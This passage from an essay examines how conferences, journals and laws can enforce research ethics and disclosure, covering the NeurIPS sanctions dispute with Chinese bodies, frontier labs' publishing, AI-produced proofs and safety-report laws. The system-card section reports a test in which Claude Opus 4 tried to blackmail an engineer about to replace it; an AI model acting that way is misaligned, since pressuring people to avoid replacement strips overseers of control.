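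The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. On 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. Researchers outside China also protested. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers even though the rule did not affect her, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

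NeurIPS backed down later the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. It limited the bar to SDNs and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them, and said it would consider papers from institutions the government classes as "Non-SDN". Some news reports had said the original rule covered only the SDN list. The correction would not have helped Huawei if it had been on that list.

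The explanation is believable because the corrected rule matches NeurIPS's earlier practice. The drafting was also evidently careless, since even the corrected page places the sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury. But the protests probably sped up the correction. It is hard to say which mattered most, because NeurIPS heard from the CCF, CAST and many individual researchers within about three days.

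### How a government can stop counting papers

A NeurIPS paper helps an author's career only if employers and funders give credit for it. The China Computer Federation (CCF) sorts conferences into classes, which Chinese universities use in promotion and performance reviews, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese article on another large AI conference. The CCF can therefore make a paper less useful to its author by downgrading the conference, even though it has no power over the conference itself.

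The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) used this power more cautiously than some reports suggested. Its *Statement* (2026) bars authors from citing NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" when applying for CAST-funded projects. But CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence if China's national societies have evaluated them fairly. The statement does not mention other funders or universities, so an author could still receive credit from them.

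The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept to its position after the apology, and CAST does not seem to have changed it since. The informal effect may have been larger than the formal one. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, because they feared that people in China would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers. Young researchers have to guess how a promotion panel will judge their choice years later, so it is safest for them to publish elsewhere.

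In the first section's model, this makes authors less willing to follow a conference's rules, because they comply only if the trouble of complying is less than p(v − f). For the academic facing careful venues, that limit is 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. Suppose half of v comes from jobs and grants that the government influences, and the government stops counting the paper toward them. Then v falls to 5 and the limit to 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4. If the government also improves a domestic conference so that f rises to 4, the limit falls to 0.8, no higher than the company's in the earlier example.

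China has started on the second step. CAST is redirecting its NeurIPS travel money to domestic conferences and to international ones it thinks treat Chinese scholars properly. The Wire China's source, who helps run a domestic AI conference, said CAST and other national bodies had asked organisers how their meetings could become more competitive.

For a project that no ethics committee would approve, the second step matters more than the first. If v falls to 5 and nothing else changes, the academic's expected return drops from 4.6 to 3.6, further below the project's cost of 6. The academic goes ahead only if a domestic conference is worth more than 5 and does not ask about ethics review. A boycott of NeurIPS would therefore do little harm to research ethics if its replacements had similar rules.

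### How much NeurIPS needs Chinese authors

NeurIPS would have lost a great deal if the boycott had succeeded. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China while top papers come from the US* (2026) found that at ICLR, another leading conference, Chinese institutions had about 40 per cent of author affiliations on ordinary papers and 30 per cent on the 4 per cent of papers chosen for talks, while American institutions had roughly the reverse. AI World says this is consistent with its findings for NeurIPS 2025.

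Chinese researchers also review papers for NeurIPS, which used 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. A boycott would have removed some reviewers, but boycotting authors would also have withdrawn their own submissions, leaving fewer papers to review. The greater danger was to the conference's standing. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports a study that found more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. If most of those in China avoided the conference, it could hardly claim to show the best work in the field, and its papers would be less valuable to everyone else.

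NeurIPS does not appear to have published a breakdown of its 2026 submissions by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese authors stayed away. Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese researchers continued to participate. The conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, has invited Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, to speak. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu as the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. The organisers still include a tutorial chair from Peking University. In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, a "significant increase" on the previous year, but did not say where they came from. This evidence reveals little about junior authors, who have more to fear from a promotion panel than established scientists do.

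Another conference offers some evidence that Chinese authors don't simply follow official rankings. The CCF recently moved the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from its A class to its B class. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 per cent of the total. 雷峰网 concludes that people may overestimate the influence of CCF rankings, and that authors value IJCAI for subjects such as planning and knowledge representation. That may be too strong, because some authors may have submitted before they heard about the change, and a B-class paper still earns some credit. Submitting to a downgraded conference is also safer than submitting to one that national bodies have denounced.

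The meeting in Bremen showed that a host country's government can also keep participants away. China had the most registered participants, 669, but not all of them seem to have come. Bo An, one of the organisers, said this was largely because visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had turned many of them down.

### The IEEE and Huawei's reviewers in 2019

The CCF had used similar tactics seven years earlier. In May 2019 the US government imposed export controls on Huawei and 68 affiliated companies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international association registered in New York that publishes many journals, responded by restricting those companies' employees from editing or reviewing papers. Its president told members in an email that the IEEE had acted quickly to protect volunteers from legal risk and possibly "significant penalties" (Moura,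 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*).

The CCF said it would suspend all its dealings with the IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. The IEEE asked the American government whether the controls applied to its publications and learned that they did not, as the South China Morning Post reported. It lifted the restriction on 2 June, within days of announcing it.

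This restriction was much milder than the one NeurIPS published. Huawei's staff could still submit papers and attend conferences, according to a news report carried by RICentral, so they lost no credit for their own work. Yet the CCF threatened to break off relations. Chinese researchers seem to have objected at least as much to the insult of being judged unfit to review as to any practical loss.

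In both cases, the organisers could give way without defying their government because American law required less than they had first thought. If the Treasury added Huawei to the SDN list, then as NeurIPS reads the law, it would have to refuse the company's papers, however many Chinese scientists stayed away.

The government sometimes relaxes its own rules. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under trade embargoes. This let the IEEE's journals continue reviewing and editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked for exemptions for sanctioned institutions.

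Some researchers want the NeurIPS Foundation to leave the United States. Holding the conference in Sydney does not free the foundation from American rules, because it is still an American corporation. Moving the foundation would free it from some of those rules, but it would then have to obey another government's sanctions. A small neutral country might be a better home, though researchers who published there would still depend on employers and funders elsewhere to give them credit for their papers.

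### Would authors accept a shared ethics rule?

An ethics rule might meet less resistance than a sanctions rule because authors can comply with it. A scientist at Huawei could have complied with the March handbook only by changing jobs, but a scientist who plans an experiment on people can apply to an ethics committee first. An ethics rule also applies to Americans, whereas CAST objected to a "unilateral" American list. Chinese regulations already required ethics review when He Jiankui edited embryos.

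Authors seem to tolerate conditions that apply to everyone. In 2026 IJCAI started charging $100 for each extra paper when an author appeared on more than one, and used the money to pay reviewers. The share of submissions whose authors had submitted no other paper rose from 25 to 40 per cent, and Chinese authors still submitted in huge numbers. NeurIPS has had ethics rules since 2020, and they do not appear to have provoked a Chinese boycott. But NeurIPS has rejected so few papers on ethical grounds that authors have had little to resist. A rule that excluded several hundred papers a year would be a better test.

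Researchers who have to follow a rule made abroad may see it as one more foreign demand. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, wrote after the dispute, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." The complaint applies to an ethics code as well as to a sanctions list. The ACL had a similar worry about reviewers who demand "IRB approval". Calling a rule ethical does not resolve the disagreement, because CAST also appealed to ethics against NeurIPS when it promised to support conferences that "abide by the ethics of the academic community".

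The disputes over transplants and Uyghur DNA show how the two kinds of rule can overlap. Journals retracted those papers over consent and ethics approval, but nearly all the authors were Chinese. An editor may see such a retraction as the ordinary application of a universal standard, while the authors may see it as an attack on their government, which may well agree. Even a neutral rule is harder to follow in some countries than in others, because access to ethics committees is unequal.

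I think the first view is right about rules that ask for little more than national law already does. A conference could probably require approval from a competent local committee for risky experiments on people without starting a boycott, if it announced the rule well before the deadline and gave authors without a committee somewhere to apply. The second view is more convincing when a rule forbids research that a government wants its scientists to do, such as work on police databases. The government can then protect its scientists by giving them credit for papers at venues without the rule.

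It would help if an international body wrote the rule, as the World Medical Association did for medicine, and if Chinese and American conferences adopted it together. The CCF could enforce the rule more effectively than NeurIPS can, by giving its top grade only to conferences that check for ethics approval. Chinese authors could then no longer avoid the requirement by publishing in a domestic venue.

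That kind of agreement may get harder to reach. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration between Chinese and American AI researchers peaked in 2019, and that a separate network is now forming around each country. Chinese scientists still want foreign recognition, and even the AI company DeepSeek has published in *Nature*. But as each network gains its own respected conferences, authors who dislike one side's rules will find it easier to publish with the other.

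## Do frontier AI labs need journals and conferences?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They don't need journals or conferences to make money, and in 2026 OpenAI and an Anthropic employee drew worldwide attention to mathematical results that no journal had refereed. Some of their researchers still want to publish, though, and two AI companies that published in *Nature* ended up disclosing more than they had at first. One added details that the journal's reviewers asked for. The journal published the other company's paper without its code, which the company released only after scientists protested.

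### How much AI companies publish

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies how reliable research is, and his colleagues posted the preprint *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. It counted the papers of 317 AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Company authors had led 2,077 papers. More than half of the companies had led none, so the rest averaged at least 13 each. In 2025 alone, NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers as all 317 companies had led.

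OpenAI's papers received nearly 40 per cent of the citations. Citations build up over years, so this may partly reflect how OpenAI used to publish. Its GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2020. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it issued its own technical report. The report left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and gave competition and safety as the reasons.

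The preprint leaves out Google, a large omission because Google was the largest contributor to NeurIPS until 2025. Google DeepMind can't be a unicorn because its parent company has been publicly traded since 2004, and the AI researchers at Microsoft and Meta also work for public companies. A count of papers led by company authors also misses work in which employees joined a team led by a university scientist.

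A count of the scientific literature also leaves out some of what a company itself calls a publication. OpenAI's website lists under "Publication" a test of laboratory skills for AI agents and an account of how its software found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Some of this may be good research, but the company chose what to report, and no editor could have asked how it did the work.

The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier labs had also become more secretive and were publishing less research. In response, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was trying to persuade academics to publish more openly.

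### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind once published some of its most valuable ideas. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had become much more careful about publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, which said that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

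One researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer is the design behind almost all current language models. Google researchers presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. With that in mind, a company may decide that publishing an important method would do it more harm than good. The deterrence model assumes that whoever runs a project gains something from publishing, which may no longer be true for such a paper.

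Under these rules, DeepMind must approve a paper on generative AI before it goes to a conference. A six-month embargo only delays the conference's ethics review. A block is worse because it can withhold the papers outsiders most need, such as those that reveal a product's weaknesses, and so make the published record look better than the research behind it.

### Revenue and investors

Labs earn most of their money by selling access to their models. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic sold about $81 billion worth of shares when it went public that month, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. DeepMind can rely on its parent company, Alphabet, which took in $403 billion in 2025 and another $230 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures collected by Luu, in *How accurate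 have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

None of this money depends directly on peer-reviewed papers. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes useful code. Medical products are different, since a patient can't tell whether a blood test is accurate. Months before *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the failings of Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing company, Ioannidis pointed out that it had published no peer-reviewed research. He later studied other highly valued health start-ups, and MedCity News (2019) reports that only 34 of the 425 papers from those that were still privately owned were highly cited.

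Even in health care, investors don't seem to have minded when companies published little. Ioannidis and his colleagues looked at nearly 50 companies and found no correlation between a company's valuation and its number of peer-reviewed papers, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Investors bet billions on health-care start-ups with paltry publication records*. With so few companies, the study could have missed a modest effect. But if investors cared little about papers on diagnostic tests and drugs, I doubt they care more about papers on chatbots.

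Scientific prestige may still be worth money to a lab. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026), independent researcher Brandon Yates argues that AI companies used scientific results to generate hype before selling shares. He also thinks they benefit whenever a scientist names ChatGPT or Claude in a paper's methods or acknowledgements, because the mention is advertising that the company didn't have to write. He offers no figures but suggests counting how often the names appear. If he is right, labs gain from the scientific literature without submitting anything to it.

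### Mathematical results without a journal

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on Twitter that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. This 87-year-old conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move each point in space to another point. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the move, which would mean that two different points never end up in the same place.

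Alpöge's formulas have a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet they send both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). He linked to an online calculator so readers could check this. Hammersley (2026) reports in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that mathematicians confirmed the result and the popular science press covered it within a day. The tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July. A journal could have added very little, except perhaps a better explanation of how the counterexample came about.

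Most proofs are much harder to check. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and found within 88 hours that the equations can break down. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step. Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* describes the dispute over credit that the announcement set off.

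Mathematicians tried to influence what OpenAI did next. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, declared that using well-known open problems to test AI damages the subject. OpenAI had asked several mathematicians to join its own advisory board. They declined and instead formed an independent group of nine unpaid members, according to *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, a 2026 article in The Harvard Crimson. One member, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, complained that AI-generated mathematics often includes plagiarism and that usually no human will take responsibility for it.

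The group could only advise. In its first statement, it said that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models, according to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 files of results from such tests anyway. The association called this "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

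### The Yang–Mills committee

Three weeks later OpenAI announced three more discoveries, and this time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the process changed in response to academics' feedback.

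One of the results was OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, took charge of the proof and at first kept it private. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking that its definitions were standard in physics and mathematics, and promised a day's notice before releasing any of the material.

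The committee's check was worthwhile. As the committee explains in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one the company announced. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction relies.

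This is roughly what a good journal's referees would have done, and the committee finished within a month. But other scientists objected to the secrecy. On 25 November the committee decided that a group like itself should not set the policy on delays, and released everything it was still withholding, marked as unassessed. It wants a professional society to organise a discussion about short, fixed delays.

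OpenAI did need these experts, because without them few people would have known what the proof established and the company would have found it harder to get credit for it. That gives respected scientists some bargaining power, which they used to change how OpenAI presents results. They don't seem to have changed what it works on, since the company announced three more discoveries within weeks of the advice to stop testing advanced problems.

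OpenAI is also becoming a publisher. In November it started a science blog for findings from its own staff, their collaborators and "the broader scientific community", according to OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*. For an academic whose paper a journal has refused, the blog could be a much better fallback than an obscure journal. That will depend partly on what OpenAI's editors ask about consent and ethics approval.

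### System cards

The main public document about a new model is usually a system card, also called a model card, which is the company's own report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. These reports can be detailed and unflattering. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was more than 100 pages long and described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Few journals would print anything that long, and none could have peer-reviewed it before the release.

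The company decides when the model card appears and what goes into it, including in many cases what outside testers may say. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Yet Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) recounts that Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later and that British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. A journal editor can hold a paper until a missing section arrives, but people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time critics saw that it had no card.

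### Do researchers leave when they can't publish?

A lab that doesn't need to publish papers may still need researchers who want to. DeepMind attracted many of its scientists by offering something close to academic research, with better pay and more computing power. If they leave when DeepMind stops them from publishing, journals and conferences have some indirect influence over the lab.

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers' careers, has the best figures. It used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's share of the ten companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from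 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

Over the same period, rivals offered enormous salaries, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. DeepMind also reorganised itself around Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. Someone who left for that reason might have left even if DeepMind had let them publish every paper.

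Where the leavers went also counts against publication as the main cause:

| Destination of people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months | Share |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Meta | 21% |
| OpenAI | 14% |
| Everywhere else | 40% |

OpenAI publishes brief technical reports on its own website, so people who cared most about publishing freely would have had little reason to join. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Young, fast-growing companies have few long-serving staff to lose, which inflates both ratios, but neither company seems to have trouble recruiting.

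Zeki's breakdown by field gives the publication theory slightly more support. Specialists in language and multimodal models, the area most affected by the embargo, made up 19.2 per cent of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6 per cent of its new staff. If about two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained around 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, which isn't the net loss Nolan describes. They are also the people rival labs most want to hire, so a high rate of departures would be unsurprising under any publication policy.

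Papers may matter more before somebody joins a lab. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. According to the study's model, researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. Companies may have been looking at talent rather than citations, but a student who hopes for a job at OpenAI has good reason to want a NeurIPS paper. A conference can therefore influence people who want to work at a lab, but it loses some of that influence once they are hired.

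### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet also owns, and *Nature* published their paper on 8 May 2024. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version alongside a *Nature* paper in 2021, but the AlphaFold 3 paper came with only pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that won't run on a computer. Other scientists could run the model on a DeepMind website for non-commercial work, but the site allowed only ten predictions a day and limited which molecules they could study.

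*Nature*'s policy was that authors should share code central to their claims, but editors could make exceptions. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's paper, asked repeatedly for the code and didn't get it. The editors could have refused to publish until DeepMind shared the code, at least with the reviewers, but they published the paper anyway.

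Dunbrack and nine other scientists then wrote *Nature* an open letter that more than a thousand people eventually signed. They argued that nobody could properly test the paper's claims through a website with a daily limit. On 13 May, five days after publication, a DeepMind vice-president announced that the company would release the model for academic use within six months. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial later that month, pointing out that companies do much of the world's research and that journals want them to publish it.

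DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024. Academics could also apply to use the model's weights for non-commercial work. By then several other teams, including one at the Chinese company Baidu, had used the published description to build similar models, so DeepMind gave away less than it would have in May.

The protesters deserve most of the credit for this concession. *Nature*'s rule helped them because they could accuse the journal of breaking its own standard. DeepMind also had reasons to listen, since it wanted to be known for science and structural biologists, whose goodwill it needed for that, were the model's main users outside the company. Its founder Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that October for the earlier AlphaFold work. They could hardly have won it if biologists had been unable to use and test that work.

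### DeepSeek-R1 and its reviewers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps. It posted a preprint and let anyone download the weights. It then submitted a paper to *Nature*, which published it on 17 September after eight experts reviewed it. *Nature* described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. It also published the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

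The reviewers thought the first version said too little about safety, so the authors added a section explaining how they had tested R1 for harmful answers and how it compared with rival models. Reviewers also worried about contamination, which inflates a model's scores when its training data includes test questions. The authors described how they had tried to remove such questions, and tested R1 on problems that came out after its release. They also said more about the training data and toned down language that made the model sound human.

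In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, and the claim became a public controversy. DeepSeek later told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, but conceded that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. The reviewers got this answer in writing but could not inspect the training data themselves.

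The paper's supplementary material also gave the cost of turning the base model into R1, about $294,000. That was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. It is less clear whether DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 figure in response to the reviewers or because it was happy to advertise it.

This is better evidence for gatekeeping than AlphaFold 3, because the journal's own process produced most of the new information. DeepSeek probably wanted the credibility of a journal paper, since foreign critics had questioned the company's costs and originality. But people had downloaded R1 millions of times before the paper came out, so the reviewers could affect only how it was described.

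Both disputes were also about disclosure. No reviewer had to decide whether to reject a valuable model because its makers had skipped an ethics committee, so we can't tell from either case whether *Nature* would reject one for that reason.

### Which labs, staff and projects are exposed

A refusal hurts a lab only when somebody outside the company has to believe a claim that they can't easily check. My estimates for different kinds of work are as follows:

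| Work | Who has to be convinced | Cost to the lab if journals refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing product changes on users | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Training and selling a new model | Customers, who can try it | Very small |
| Mathematical proofs | Specialists, helped by proof software | Small |
| Tools for biologists | Scientists who need to trust the predictions | Moderate |
| Drugs tested on patients | Regulators and doctors | Large |

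Google DeepMind has historically been the most exposed of the three big labs to pressure from journals and conferences because it does so much natural science, but that may be changing. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects, including Gemini, over the previous year. But it has also been recruiting specialists in machine learning for science, who will probably expect to publish.

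Anthropic may become more exposed to pressure from journals. In June 2026 Jumper left DeepMind to join it, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Hammersley notes that the company has also announced a programme to discover treatments for neglected diseases. If it ever tests a drug on people, it will face the same rules on registration and ethics approval as any drug company, and doctors will expect to read about the trial in a journal. Those rules would apply to the trial, but not to the language model that helped to find the drug.

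University scientists who work with a lab have the most to lose if a journal refuses their study. OpenAI announced one physics preprint with five authors. Three had only academic affiliations, and a fourth worked for both Vanderbilt University and OpenAI. Physics calculations don't need ethics review, but a similar team's study of how chatbots affect depressed teenagers would. If a journal refused that study, the academics would lose the credit, while the company could still use the results. The academics therefore have a reason to insist on ethics review before the study starts, when the company needs their cooperation.

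Junior employees who may want to return to a university are in a similar position. A senior engineer with valuable shares and no plans to leave has much less to worry about.

The lab can also choose which of its studies to submit. It might send a journal a careful experiment on consenting volunteers and withhold a test that changed how a chatbot spoke to a million customers. An editor would be more likely to object to the test, but would probably never hear of it.

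## Could publication rules be tied to something the labs do need?

A frontier AI lab can avoid an editor by not submitting a paper, but it needs customers and investors, and it has to obey the law where it does business. Reformers could take the journals' rule (no recognition without proof of review) and make it a condition of sales, investment or legal compliance. That would probably get labs to fill in a register or publish a safety report, but it would rarely stop a profitable project. Labs would also try to control what the reports contain, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it cut most of the key evidence from an outside assessment of its research.

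### How much a gatekeeper would have to withhold

The deterrence model separates these two aims. Suppose a buyer or regulator who notices a missing review can take away s of the company's rewards. Complying with a rule that costs c is then worthwhile if

c < p(v − f + s)

With the company's earlier figures (p = 0.8, v = 3, f = 2), the limit was 0.8. If a government that supplies 5 of the company's 100 in profit refuses to buy unreviewed models, the limit rises to 0.8 × (1 + 5) = 4.8. Even a fairly small customer can therefore enforce a rule that costs the company little.

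A project that no reviewer would approve is much harder to stop. The company gives it up only if the expected return, now 102.2 − 0.8s, is less than the project's cost of 60, so the gatekeeper would have to control about 53 of the 100. A legal ban might control that much, but a single customer is very unlikely to.

### A register of large training runs

Trial registration worked in medicine partly because it cost little and editors could easily check when a trial was registered. In an AI version, a company would register each large training run before starting it, listing the run's purpose, the dangerous abilities it might produce and the people who had reviewed the safety plan. Governments could refuse to buy unregistered models, and cloud companies could refuse to run them.

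The US Commerce Department came close to this in September 2024, when it proposed making developers report on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, commented on the proposal, according to its *Updates* page. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal. Two months later METR asked the government to prepare to require both outside oversight of developers' safety plans and reports of training runs above a certain size.

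The European Union already has part of such a register. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The company often knows this before training ends, because it must reserve chips in advance. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. But a company can give notice without showing that anybody reviewed its plans, and buyers don't have to consult the list.

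Checking would be harder than in medicine, because outsiders can't see a training run in a private data centre. Detection would depend on chip sellers and cloud companies reporting what their customers do, and no cloud company could cut off Google, which owns its data centres. A developer could also split a run into stages and count each one separately, or write a registry entry too vague to be useful, as some drug companies did when they registered trials without naming a main outcome.

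Registering safety tests might be more useful than registering training runs. If a company listed its tests before running them, readers could ask about any missing from the system card. This would make it harder to hide unwelcome results, as DeepMind reportedly did when it blocked papers that made Gemini look bad. But a company could still run the tests informally first and register only those it expected to pass.

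Internet companies run experiments on users all the time, so a register of them would need a narrower scope, perhaps only tests of persuasion or tests on people in distress. Companies would then argue about which experiments counted. Facebook, for example, would probably have called its emotional contagion study routine.

### Capability claims without evidence of review

Journals and conferences could refuse to publish a claim about what a model can do unless the lab showed that outsiders had reviewed any dangerous tests before they were run. This would restrain a lab only when it needed the venue's endorsement, as DeepSeek apparently did when it answered *Nature*'s reviewers. Otherwise the lab could announce the result on its own website.

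Mathematics already ties a reward to publication. To qualify for one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes, a solution must appear in a recognised outlet and then gain general acceptance over at least two years. OpenAI drew worldwide attention to its Navier–Stokes proof without waiting for publication or acceptance, and the $1 million prize is tiny compared with its revenue.

The people who run benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, may have more influence, because companies quote the scores when they launch a product. But a company can run a public benchmark itself, so the organisers can withhold a score only if they keep the questions secret and do the testing themselves. Even then, the company can advertise its score on a different benchmark.

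### Codes for individual researchers

A professional code could apply to researchers wherever they worked. Doctors already face something like this because they need a licence. An editor who reports a doctor to the licensing body may put the doctor's career at risk, including jobs that don't involve publishing.

AI researchers don't need a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, has a code of ethics and can discipline members who break it, but someone can work at a frontier lab without joining. A code would matter more if universities refused to hire people who had worked on unreviewed experiments, though that would mainly affect employees who hoped to return to academia.

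Compulsory licences would also cover the rest, though a legislature would have to decide who needed one. Companies might move the work to a country that doesn't require licences, or have AI systems do more of it and make one licensed employee answerable for many experiments. A code could still help an employee who wanted to refuse an order, because citing a shared rule is easier than raising a private objection.

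### Laws that require safety reports

California, New York and the European Union have gone furthest in requiring disclosure by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a start date of 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026.

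| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Information on safety protocols | Summary of training content |
| Must report to officials | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents, within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

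These laws can work without anyone refusing anything. In California, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a new model, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside review, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

At OpenAI's reported revenue of about $50 billion a year, $1 million is roughly ten minutes' revenue. Three per cent of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, enough to matter even to OpenAI. Most of what European officials receive stays private, though. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of its most powerful models. The company publishes a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

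A company can also meet a publication duty with a heavily redacted report. California allows companies to remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could read the removed text later, but customers have to decide about the model without it.

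### What evaluators may publish

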